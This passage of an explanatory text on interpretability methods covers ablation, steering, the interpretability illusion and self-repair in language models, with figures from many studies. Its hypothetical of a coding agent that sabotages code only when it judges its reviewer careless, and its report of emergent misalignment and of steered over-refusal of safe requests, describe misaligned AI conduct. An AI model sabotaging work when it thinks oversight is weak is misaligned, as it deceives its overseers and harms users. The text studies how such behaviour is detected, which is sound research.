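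Removing a component may also remove a closely related ability. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) trained a model on narrow bad advice, which made 27.7% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. Removing a small set of directions throughout training reduced this to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. But the ablation also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so its effect was not specific to the broad misalignment.

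Checks like these need a measure that ablation can change. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's arithmetic questions correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. Huang instead measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still fall. By this measure, ablating the five heads that mattered most for a copying task affected copying somewhat more than arithmetic. The advantage over random heads was not statistically significant, and it was weaker in a larger rerun.

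Finally, the test must use different prompts from those used to find the component. With 50 prompts and 8,192 dimensions, some direction will separate almost any two groups of prompts, even if the grouping is random. Huang chose five heads using half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Their average effect was 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for other heads from the same layers, so the effect was not an accident of how the heads were selected.

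### Llama's clarifying questions

*From Behavior to Mechanism*, by Jalal-Kamali, includes most of these controls. The prompts were 100 ordinary requests with a mild conflict of values or a sensitive premise, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." They contained no additional pressure to answer badly. A panel of language models labeled the responses by majority vote. In a first evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B gave a substantive answer to 58 of the prompts. The other 42 responses were labeled "derails", which covers off-task and unclear responses, but in most of them Llama asked for clarification.

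Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half. He used one half to compute a direction, which was the difference between the average layer-40 activations for derails and for other responses. The activations were recorded just before Llama began to answer. The 50 test prompts came from the other half.

He began with a steering sweep, adding the direction at layer 40 with different strengths. A negative strength subtracts it.

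| Strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails among the 50 test prompts | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The direction clearly affects the behaviour. The 0% does not show that it is also necessary, because subtracting a direction is different from removing it. The median activation at this layer has a length of 12.1, so a strength of −12 pushes the activation far in the opposite direction. Derails could disappear at that strength even if the model did not need the direction to produce them.

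Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction by projecting it out at all 80 layers. He then swapped the two halves of the prompts, fitting a new direction on the half he had first used for testing and testing it on the other half. He had Llama output the most probable token at each step, so random sampling could not account for differences between runs.

| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Derails with no ablation | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
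| Derails with a random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Derails with the fitted direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Prompts that stopped derailing under the fitted ablation | 14 | 18 |
| Prompts that started derailing under the fitted ablation | 2 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain these results. If the ablation had no effect, each label that changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would then be about 0.004, and the probability of an 18 to 0 split would be about 0.000008.

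Ablating a random direction as a control changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one split and 44 in the other, but left the derail rate almost the same. However, Jalal-Kamali matched the random direction to the fitted one only in length, and ablating it probably removed far less from the activations. He also reports no test of unrelated abilities under ablation. Matching the amount removed and adding such a test would rule out general disruption more convincingly.

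The direction is a large contributor to derailing, but it is not necessary, because Llama still derailed on 9 prompts in the first split and 5 in the second with the direction removed from every layer. The necessity score of Barez and colleagues measures the share of the behaviour that ablation removes. The direction scores 1 − 9/21 = 0.57 in the first split and 1 − 5/23 = 0.78 in the second.

The remaining derails may come from another mechanism Llama has for asking clarifying questions, or from later components compensating for the ablation. The fitted direction may also be slightly wrong. If both fits miss a common underlying direction by equal and unrelated errors, their cosine similarity of 0.82 implies that ablating either one leaves about 18% of the signal along that direction. A more accurate estimate might therefore remove more derails. The experiment shows that these two fitted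 directions are not necessary, but another direction, or a larger set of directions, could still be.

Even a result of 0 in 50 would have supported a necessity claim only for prompts like these, and the true rate could still have been a few per cent.

### What each outcome supports

| Outcome of the ablation | Claim it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour disappears and other abilities survive | The component is necessary on the tested prompts, under this ablation | Whether other prompts trigger another route, and whether the behaviour persists at a rate too low for the sample to show |
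| The behaviour becomes rarer or weaker and other abilities survive | The component is a contributor and is not necessary | Whether the rest comes from another route or from a signal that the ablation missed |
| The behaviour is unchanged | The component is not necessary on the tested prompts, under this ablation | Whether the model does not use the component or has a backup for it |
| The model is generally damaged | The model needs the component, or cannot tolerate the replacement value | Whether the component has any specific role in the behaviour |

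An ablation that damages a model's general abilities can easily be mistaken for a successful one. If it leaves a coding agent unable to write working code, sabotage will fall to zero along with the agent's useful work. Using a milder replacement value or ablating a narrower component may separate the effect on sabotage from the general damage.

An unchanged result after ablation supports the claim that a component is unnecessary only if the experiment worked as intended. The code must remove the right component, the rest of the model must not write the removed direction back, and the measure must be sensitive enough to detect a change.

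If removing a component leaves the behaviour unchanged, the component may play no part in it, or it may drive the behaviour in every normal run while a backup takes over when it is removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that such adjustments by later components can make ablation understate a component's importance. The backup is even harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a fully dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when a researcher examines each component separately in the intact model. Both can have the same activation and no ablation effect, and they differ only once the main component is removed.

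## Adding a direction to test whether it is sufficient

Ablating a component that is inactive on the test prompts changes nothing, even if activating it would cause sabotage. Steering can detect such a component because the researcher activates it and observes whether sabotage follows.

### Layer and strength

At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h + αv

where v is the direction and α sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed activation. Researchers often repeat the addition at every token of the prompt and of the model's answer, as Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha did in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026).

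Adding v too late in the network leaves few layers to turn it into behaviour, while at a very early layer the model may not yet represent the concept along v. The refusal directions that worked best for Cheng and colleagues came from layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B, all near the middle of the model. Experimenters have to search for a layer and strength that work, so the final test needs prompts that were not used in the search, as it does for ablation.

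The effect of a given α depends on the length of the activation. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that activations grow longer from layer to layer, and that most current models rescale them before each attention and MLP stage. Steering therefore changes the input to those stages mainly by turning the activation. Suppose v has length 1 and is perpendicular to the activation. With α = 12, steering turns an activation of length 12 by 45 degrees, but one of length 120 by less than 6 degrees. The same α can therefore have almost no effect at one layer and produce incoherent text at another.

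Researchers therefore sweep over α. A steady rise, like the one Jalal-Kamali found in Llama's derails, is better evidence than a jump at the top of the range, where the model may be breaking down.

### Keeping activations in their normal range

The simplest check is to measure the strength along v on prompts that produce the behaviour naturally, then choose α so that steered activations have similar strengths. In the earlier two-dimensional example, harmful prompts had an average strength of 7 along the refusal direction. Adding the full difference of averages raised one prompt's strength from 4.8 to 9.8, whereas an α of 0.44 would have raised it to 7. If the model refuses only at 9.8, the test provides little evidence about how the model behaves at strengths it reaches without steering.

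An activation can have a normal strength along every direction the researcher checks and still combine those strengths in an abnormal way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.4r from its centre.

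Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common methods, including patching along a difference of averages, move the activations of real models. They calculated how much the changed activations would have to move to match the natural ones, and compared natural activations with each other as a baseline. The distance was above the baseline for all three methods. Such a shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway that the model does not use on natural inputs.

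Other controls test whether v specifically produces the effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) lists random directions of matched length, naturally occurring replacement values, strength sweeps and tests of unrelated abilities. A random direction of matched length is a fairer control for steering than for ablation, because adding it moves the activation as far as adding αv does.

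Tests on unrelated prompts can reveal that a direction is too broad. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests more often. The rate of false refusals on safe requests, such as how to kill a process in Linux, rose from 4% to 16%. At twice the steering strength, the model fully refused 53% of safe requests. A direction like this can produce refusal without being specific to harmful requests.

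### What a successful test shows

When Cheng and colleagues added their refusal directions on 100 harmless prompts, Gemma refused all 100, Qwen 98 and Llama 97. On these prompts, adding the direction was sufficient for refusal in Gemma and nearly sufficient in the other two models.

Steering can also shift behaviour the wrong way on individual prompts. Azizi and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that steering vectors did this on 30–50% of inputs. Such a vector could still increase the behaviour on average, but it would not be sufficient to produce it.

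If adding v produces the behaviour, then v can cause it, but v may not be what normally causes it. Without steering, the model may never activate v strongly, or may usually produce the behaviour by other means. This matters to a company that wants to monitor v or explain the unsteered model's behaviour.

### The interpretability illusion

A direction can produce the right output by a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. They studied a form of patching that copies only the activation's strength along v from one run into another.

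The misleading direction has a disconnected part, which differs between the two prompts but has no effect on the output, and a dormant part, which could change the output but has the same value on both prompts. Patching along either part alone would not change the output. Patching along their sum transfers some of the difference in the disconnected part into the dormant part, which can then change the output.

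Makelov and colleagues give the example of a small network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output therefore equals x, and the signal passes only through h₃. h₁ is disconnected from the output, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0.

With an input of 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. With an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. We now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from the second run into the first. The strength along v is 5/√2 in the second run and 1/√2 in the first, so the patch adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, but h₃ is still 1. The patch changed the output through h₂, which is always zero in a normal run.

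The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 small, on the prompts in which Mary or John receives something. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answer. Among the neurons of one MLP layer, DAS found a direction that reduced the correct name's lead by 46.7%. Without its disconnected part, the direction reduced the lead by only 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased it. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same check. It reduced the lead by 140.7%, reversing the preference, and by 127.5% without the part that the relevant later heads ignore.

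MLP layers are especially prone to this problem. The layer in question has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, and using evidence beyond a direction's effect on the answer to check its role.

### Replies to Makelov and colleagues

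Several developers of DAS reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They regard the results as ordinary facts about how networks spread information across neurons.

They also argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a genuine direction. In the small network, h₃ is the genuine route, but its direction, (0, 0, 1), also has a disconnected part. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing this part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect. That figure holds only if the shortened vector keeps its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the patching formula requires, restores the whole effect. But rescaling also restores the whole effect for the misleading direction, because what remains of both directions points along (0, 2, 1), the only direction that affects the output. The check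 therefore cannot distinguish the genuine direction from the misleading one in this network, with or without rescaling.

Wu and colleagues object that the MLP direction in GPT-2 flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components share this task, so a component that nearly halves the lead is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone. They had also reported the illusion for factual recall, using directions trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such directions probably fit only that pair.

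These objections weaken the evidence that the illusion is common in real models. They don't affect the arithmetic of the small network, which shows that a correct output after patching is not enough to establish how the model normally computes its output.

Steering with a difference of averages is less prone to this problem because a dormant part has the same value in both groups of prompts and cancels out of the difference. However, a large α can still activate neurons that are inactive in normal runs.

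Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) tested whether researchers could detect such cases. They planted extra pathways that were inactive on every test prompt in four language models, then intervened in several ways, including adding a difference of averages at various strengths. They switched the planted pathways off to find which successes depended on them.

Distance from normal activations was a poor guide to whether an intervention had succeeded by the right route. A useful measure would usually place a wrong-route success further from normal activations than a right-route one. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did so only 21–46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Liu and Chen did better by rerunning each intervention with every later MLP neuron held within its range in normal runs that gave the same answer, and measuring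 how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. This ranked the pairs correctly 82–100% of the time when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but only 39–70% of the time in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The share was about 30% on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B, but in that test Liu and Chen had kept the search away from the directions that carry most of the normal signal. The illusion therefore seems rare in ordinary use and more likely when an optimiser searches hard for any direction that works. However, this check can miss cases where every neuron stays in its normal range.

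### How steering acts inside the model

Cheng and colleagues traced how refusal steering reaches the output. An attention head computes attention scores, which determine the tokens it takes information from, and value vectors, which determine what information it takes. To freeze the scores, they ran the model without steering for each new token, saved the scores, and inserted them into a steered run. They froze the value vectors in the same way.

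In two narrower tests, they also subtracted the steering vector from the input to every value calculation or from the input to every MLP. This removes the vector's direct effect on those components but leaves any effect that reaches them through other components. They ran each test on harmless prompts, where steering induces refusal, and on harmful prompts, where subtracting the vector suppresses it.

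| What was blocked | Average loss of steering success, in percentage points | Range over three models and two sets of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to attention scores | 8.8 | 3–15 |
| All changes to value vectors | 64.0 | 47–96 |
| Direct effect on value vectors | 47.0 | 17–86 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 45.2 | 23–76 |

Refusal steering thus works mainly by changing what information the attention heads pass on, and hardly at all by changing where they get it. The losses from blocking changes to the MLPs and from blocking changes to the value vectors can overlap, because a change in one MLP alters the value vectors in later layers.

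Cheng and colleagues compared three steering vectors, derived by different methods, in Gemma and Llama. They found that 8–11% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of steering's effect on the logits. The vectors had cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, yet the connections they used overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A successful steering test therefore does not identify a unique direction, since quite different vectors can act through nearly the same connections.

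The study compares steered and unsteered runs on the same prompt, so it traces the effect of the added vector. To show that an unsteered model refuses harmful requests by the same route, researchers would also need to trace those refusals. The results cover only one behaviour and one layer per model.

### Steering in the wrong direction

A small part of a steering vector can work against the rest. Azizi and colleagues studied this in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with four behaviours and three layers per model, or 36 conditions in all. For each condition, they chose a target token that signals the intended behaviour, such as "I" for a refusal that begins "I can't". They estimated the curvature of the model's loss on that token, which is how abruptly the loss responds as the steering vector shifts in a given direction. The 15 directions with the most curvature, which they called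 "sharp", accounted for only 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length.

Azizi and colleagues isolated the sharp component, rescaled it and steered with it at ten strengths on 100 prompts. They counted a prompt as steered the wrong way if the target token ended up less likely than an opposing token. This happened on 53–100% of prompts across the 36 conditions.

These rates don't show that the sharp component reversed the behaviour, because random directions scored 60–86% in most conditions. The measure also doesn't account for the starting point, so if the unsteered model strongly favours the opposing token, steering can move the model in the intended direction and still count as a failure. The same caution applies to the finding that the full vector had the wrong sign on three of the four behaviours.

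The models' written answers are better evidence, because Azizi and colleagues compared them with unsteered answers. A vector meant to strengthen refusal of harmful requests lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer, and Llama's from 62% to 24–52%. With the sharp component removed, steering raised the rates to 88–98% for Qwen and 74–76% for Llama. The absolute rates are rough, since each comes from 50 answers scored largely by keyword. On Mistral, keyword scoring counted 12% of unsteered answers as refusals, while a language model acting as judge counted 52%.

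### When steering fails to produce the behaviour

Suppose a company adds feature F at one layer of its coding agent, at several strengths, in 500 test sessions and sees no sabotage. This rules out the claim that adding F at that layer and those strengths is sufficient for sabotage in those sessions. F may still be relevant to sabotage, and the agent may still be capable of it.

The company may have chosen the wrong layer or strength. If the strength α is too small, later layers barely respond. If it is too large, the agent may no longer write working code. The company could base α on strengths measured in natural cases of sabotage, but it may never have observed one.

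The direction may be slightly wrong, and even a small error can greatly change the result. At layer 10 of Qwen, the refusal rate was 78% without steering, 44% with the full refusal vector of Azizi and colleagues, and 68% with that vector's sign reversed. Removing the sharp component from the vector gave a rate of 98%, even though the corrected vector had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original. A researcher who tried only the original vector, with either sign, might have concluded that steering at this layer cannot increase refusal.

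The behaviour may also need a second condition. F might represent an intention to sabotage that affects the code only when the agent also represents the reviewer as careless. If every test session has a careful reviewer, adding F changes nothing, even though F could be necessary for sabotage. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out more generally that sufficiency depends on the context in which the intervention is made. The company should therefore vary the opportunity, the apparent oversight and the agent's goal along with α.

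A positive control makes a failed test more informative. The company could train a second copy of the agent to commit sabotage under known conditions, find F in that copy and confirm that adding it causes sabotage there. Suppose the same procedure then fails in the original agent, in the same scenarios and at a similar strength relative to the activations. A faulty method or a poor choice of layer is then a less likely explanation. However, training the copy may have created a link between F and sabotage that the original agent lacks, or changed the direction that represents F.

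## Measuring a component's direct and total effects

Ablating a component removes its own contribution to the model's output and also changes what later components add, because they now receive different inputs. An ablation result combines these two effects. Separating them shows why removing a component that adds a lot to the output can make little difference, and why a component can be indispensable even if it adds nothing to the output directly.

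### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take one prompt and one measure of the output, such as the logit for a particular token. Let Y(c, m) be that output when the component's own output is c and the outputs of all later components are m. In the intact run these values are c₀ and m₀. An ablation replaces c₀ with c₁, and the later components, if they are free to respond, then produce m₁. The three effects are

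total effect = Y(c₁, m₁) − Y(c₀, m₀)

direct effect = Y(c₁, m₀) − Y(c₀, m₀)

indirect effect = Y(c₀, m₁) − Y(c₀, m₀)

A component's direct effect is how much the output changes when we ablate the component but hold all later components at their original values. Its indirect effect is how much the output changes when we leave the component alone but give later components the values they would have had after the ablation.

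Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit for "baseball" and a later MLP layer subtracts 1. When a researcher sets the head's output to zero, the MLP layer subtracts nothing and another late head adds 1 more than before. The direct effect is −3, the indirect effect is +2 and the total effect is −1. The total equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects here because the contributions add. In a real network they may not, and the difference between the total effect and that sum is an interaction effect.

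An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, so the ablation results in the earlier sections are all total effects.

A researcher can calculate the direct effect on a logit without running the model again. Let σ be the factor by which the model rescales the final residual stream, and w the vector that turns the result into the token's logit. If σ keeps its value from the intact run, then

direct effect = (c₁ − c₀) · w / σ

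If c₀ · w is 6 and σ is 2, the component contributes 3 to the logit, and setting it to zero has a direct effect of −3. One intact run gives every component's direct contribution, but measuring total effects takes a separate run for each component. Before calculating these effects, researchers usually subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities.

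McGrath and colleagues point out that only components at the last token position can have a direct effect on the next token. Anything the model computes at an earlier position has to pass through an attention head first.

### Erasure and self-repair in a two-line model

McGrath and colleagues use a very small model to show how the total effect can be zero when the direct effect is not. The model has an input u, a component x that copies the input, and a later component f. Its output is

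y = x + f(x, u)

Ablating x by setting it to 0 can leave y unchanged in two ways. One is erasure, where f always equals −x. The other is self-repair in a narrow sense, where f is 0 if x equals u, and u otherwise. With an input of 1, the values are as follows.

| | x | f | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Erasure, x ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Self-repair, x ablated | 0 | 1 | 1 |

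In both cases the direct effect is −1, the indirect effect is +1 and the total effect is 0, so these effects don't distinguish the two mechanisms, but the intact run can. Under erasure, f is already cancelling x in the intact run, so the output doesn't depend on x. Under self-repair, x supplies the whole output in the intact run, and f takes over only when x is removed. A total effect of zero therefore describes x's role fairly under erasure but is misleading under self-repair.

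Later studies use "self-repair" for both, since both make the output fall by less than the component's direct contribution.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues built the small model to explain a 2023 result from their 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model. They had ablated each attention and MLP layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts like the one about Honus Wagner. For most layers and prompts, the total effect on the model's preferred token was smaller than the layer's direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break something downstream.

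They then recalculated every later layer's direct contribution in the ablated run. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while most other attention layers hardly changed. They called this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which lowered the preferred token's logit in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

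In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that adds 3 would lower the logit by only about 0.9. At layer 23, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from MLP layers suppressing the token less. This compensation is closer to the erasure row of the table than to the self-repair row.

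One earlier explanation for such compensation was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general cause because they found compensation in a model trained without dropout.

### Single heads on general text

Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads in several families of models on general text, using up to a million tokens. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured

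self-repair = change in logit − direct effect of the ablation

Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, so removing it has a direct effect of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it fell by 0.7, self-repair would be −0.2, meaning later components contributed 0.2 less to the logit without the head.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family tested. Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. An average over many prompts can therefore hide prompts with no self-repair.

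Part of the repair came from individual MLP neurons. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by adding −0.7x, their net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by only 0.3x even though the head's direct contribution was x. The difference, 0.7x, is self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. When they ablated one head in layer 30 of Llama 7B, the most responsive of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons restored a tenth of the head's direct contribution on over 40% of the tokens they examined. The neurons involved varied with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens, so a researcher could not easily prevent this kind of repair by removing a fixed list of neurons.

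It is unclear why models repair damage that never occurs in normal use. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that the residual stream holds a running estimate of the final answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains, which would make repair a side effect. Adding the output of one GPT-2 Medium head to its own input made the head contribute less, which is consistent with this explanation. But they also note informally that models don't seem to repair the loss of some basic heads, such as those that copy information from the previous token.

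Repair could also be an artefact of giving the network unusual activations. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this in a vision model by comparing ablations with disturbances of the same size that were unrelated to what the removed block had computed. The repair depended on what the block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

### Repair through normalisation

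Some repair comes from rescaling rather than from any later head or neuron. The rescaling factor σ is proportional to the length of the final residual stream. If ablating a head makes the stream shorter, the model divides by a smaller σ, and everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the output.

Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head whose output goes straight to the end of the model. If S is the rescaling factor before the ablation and S′ the factor afterwards,

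change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the direct effect is −0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, so the stream is about 2% shorter. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × −0.5 = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so self-repair is 0.19, or 38% of the head's direct contribution. A small change in length has a noticeable effect because it rescales the whole logit.

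The stream tends to shrink because a head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when several components favour the same token. Rushing and Nanda studied one late head in a 160-million-parameter model, looking at the 2% of tokens to which it contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of them when they replaced the head's output with one from other text, on 99% when they used an average, and on all of them when they used zero. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the rescaling factor fixed during the ablation.

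Holding normalisation fixed makes sense when studying how a model works, because repair through normalisation does not mean that the model has a second source for the lost information. It would be a mistake when testing a model that a company plans to deploy with the component removed, since normalisation will operate as usual in that model.

### Opposition that exists before the ablation

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, published in October 2026, proposes a single explanation. It suggests that later components already counteract an important component's signal in the intact model, and that ablating the component removes this opposing effect. Self-repair would then not need a mechanism that detects the damage or switches on in response.

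In the experiments, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. The experiments measured the margin by which the logit for the correct verdict exceeded the logit for the wrong one. In each model, setting one or two "core" neurons to the values they had on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of this margin.

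The study then placed every possible replacement value on a single scale, the dose. If a core neuron's activation is a on the statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, a replacement value v has the dose

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 sets it halfway between its activations on the two statements, and −1 sets it to its activation on the partner statement. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 5 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so the midpoint is 3. Zero ablation then has a dose of (0 − 3)/(5 − 3) = −1.5, which goes beyond the activation on the false statement. Replacing the activation with an average of 2 gives a dose of −0.5. The same type of ablation can therefore disturb the same neuron by very different amounts on different prompts, and the researcher doesn't normally know how much. This may be one reason self-repair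 looks so noisy.

Next came the later components. The study picked 81 directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. At each dose it measured how much each direction helped or hurt the correct verdict, by giving that direction its value from the partner statement and seeing how the margin changed. The results were close to a straight line:

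contribution = b + γλ

Here b is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and the slope γ is the strength of the link to them. A direction with a negative slope works against the core signal, and the study calls it a counterweight. Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 had positive slopes, which means they passed the signal on.

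For example, one neuron in Gemma 2 9B has the fitted line −0.195 − 0.653λ. It lowers the margin by about 0.85 in the intact model (λ = 1), but by only about 0.20 when the core neurons are ablated to the midpoint (λ = 0). Its contribution rises by 0.65 only because it is no longer counteracting the signal that the ablation removed, but someone might mistake this rise for the neuron compensating for the ablation.

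### How far the release account goes

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) also found opposition in undamaged models. It compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, each layer tended to partly reverse what the previous layer had just added, and changing the strength of one layer's output changed the next layer's correction. But the pattern was absent in GPT-2, which does show self-repair, so this kind of correction cannot fully explain self-repair.

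*Every Ablation Is a Dose* fitted straight lines to the results at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines predicted between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted the new results better. The test shows that the response is smooth, which counts against a sudden switch in these directions, but it does not establish the exact relationship between dose and response.

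The term "counterweight" also covers components that help. One direction in Mistral follows the line 0.302 − 0.083λ, so it adds about 0.22 to the margin in the intact model (λ = 1) and 0.30 at the midpoint (λ = 0). An observer could reasonably call it a helpful component that helps more after the ablation. Calling it released opposition requires treating its intact contribution as the sum of 0.302 from elsewhere and −0.083 from the core.

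Many ordinary ablations also fall outside the range in which the law holds. Responses level off beyond a dose of −1. When the study applied the same analysis to GPT-2 small, average replacement of one important head fell outside the range on 40% of prompt pairs. The study tested one kind of judgement, using directions chosen for their connection to it. It does not rule out that some components are inactive in the intact model and switch on only after an ablation.

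Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much each source contributed to the repair in a different task. They used the prompts in which Mary or John receives something, and zeroed heads that retrieve the right name. Some later heads suppress whichever name the model currently favours. With ten heads ablated, GPT-2 XL recovered 0.97 logits of the lost contribution. Weaker suppression by these later heads accounted for 0.32 logits of this, and the net change in all other heads and MLP layers accounted for 0.51.

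The release of known suppressors thus accounted for about a third of the repair. The other 0.51 may include the release of other suppressors, but a second experiment in the Pythia models suggests that a simple link between two components is not enough to explain it. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads, leaving it in place for the rest of the model. The later heads that had compensated for a full ablation no longer did so. They had apparently been responding to wider changes in the network rather than to the missing signal itself.

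Release therefore explains a good part of self-repair, and probably most of it in the true-or-false task, but it has not replaced the explanation that another component takes over.

### Do the two figures for normalisation conflict?

Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to normalisation. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* finds that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the response. These figures are shares of different things, so they don't contradict each other.

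| | Rushing and Nanda | *Every Ablation Is a Dose* |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | About 30% | At most 4.5% |
| Intervention | Replace a head's output with its output on unrelated text | Move core neurons towards or past their values on the opposite statement |
| What the rescaling multiplies | Everything left in the residual stream | One later neuron's contribution |
| What the result is a share of | The ablated head's direct contribution | The change in that later neuron's contribution |
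| Sample | The 2% of tokens to which each head contributes most, with each share capped between 0% and 100% | Three neurons in three models, with 50 pairs of statements for each |

The effect in the third row could by itself produce most of the gap. If S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.2 to a logit of 10, which is 40% of the 0.5 that a head contributes. The same ratio changes a neuron's contribution of −1 by only 0.02. If that contribution moves by 2 after the intervention, rescaling accounts for 1% of the change.

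The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping in a different value may leave its length unchanged or increase it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* acknowledges this and does not apply its 4.5% figure to deletions. Because that figure is low, rescaling cannot explain why the paper's counterweights change, but the figure is not evidence against Rushing and Nanda's estimate.

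The 30% figure is rough. Rushing and Nanda present it in their summary as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and its self-repair is 0.3, 30% of the contribution is 0.15, which is half of the repair. They describe the figure as an indication that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

Gupta and colleagues deleted heads and accounted for the whole loss, so their results allow a closer comparison. In six Pythia models, normalisation restored 1% to 15% of the lost direct contribution and accounted for 3% to 18% of the total repair. These shares are lower than 30%, partly because they measured the gap between two names' logits, which was only about 4. Rescaling adds less to a gap of that size than to a single logit of 10.

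### When the direct and total effects disagree

Self-repair can make an important component look useless or even harmful. In the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads that together contributed about 0.80 to the correct name's lead, and the lead rose by 0.23. When they repeated the ablation while holding the suppressing heads and the main compensating heads at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by 0.82. A researcher with only the first result might have concluded that the retrieval heads reduced the lead.

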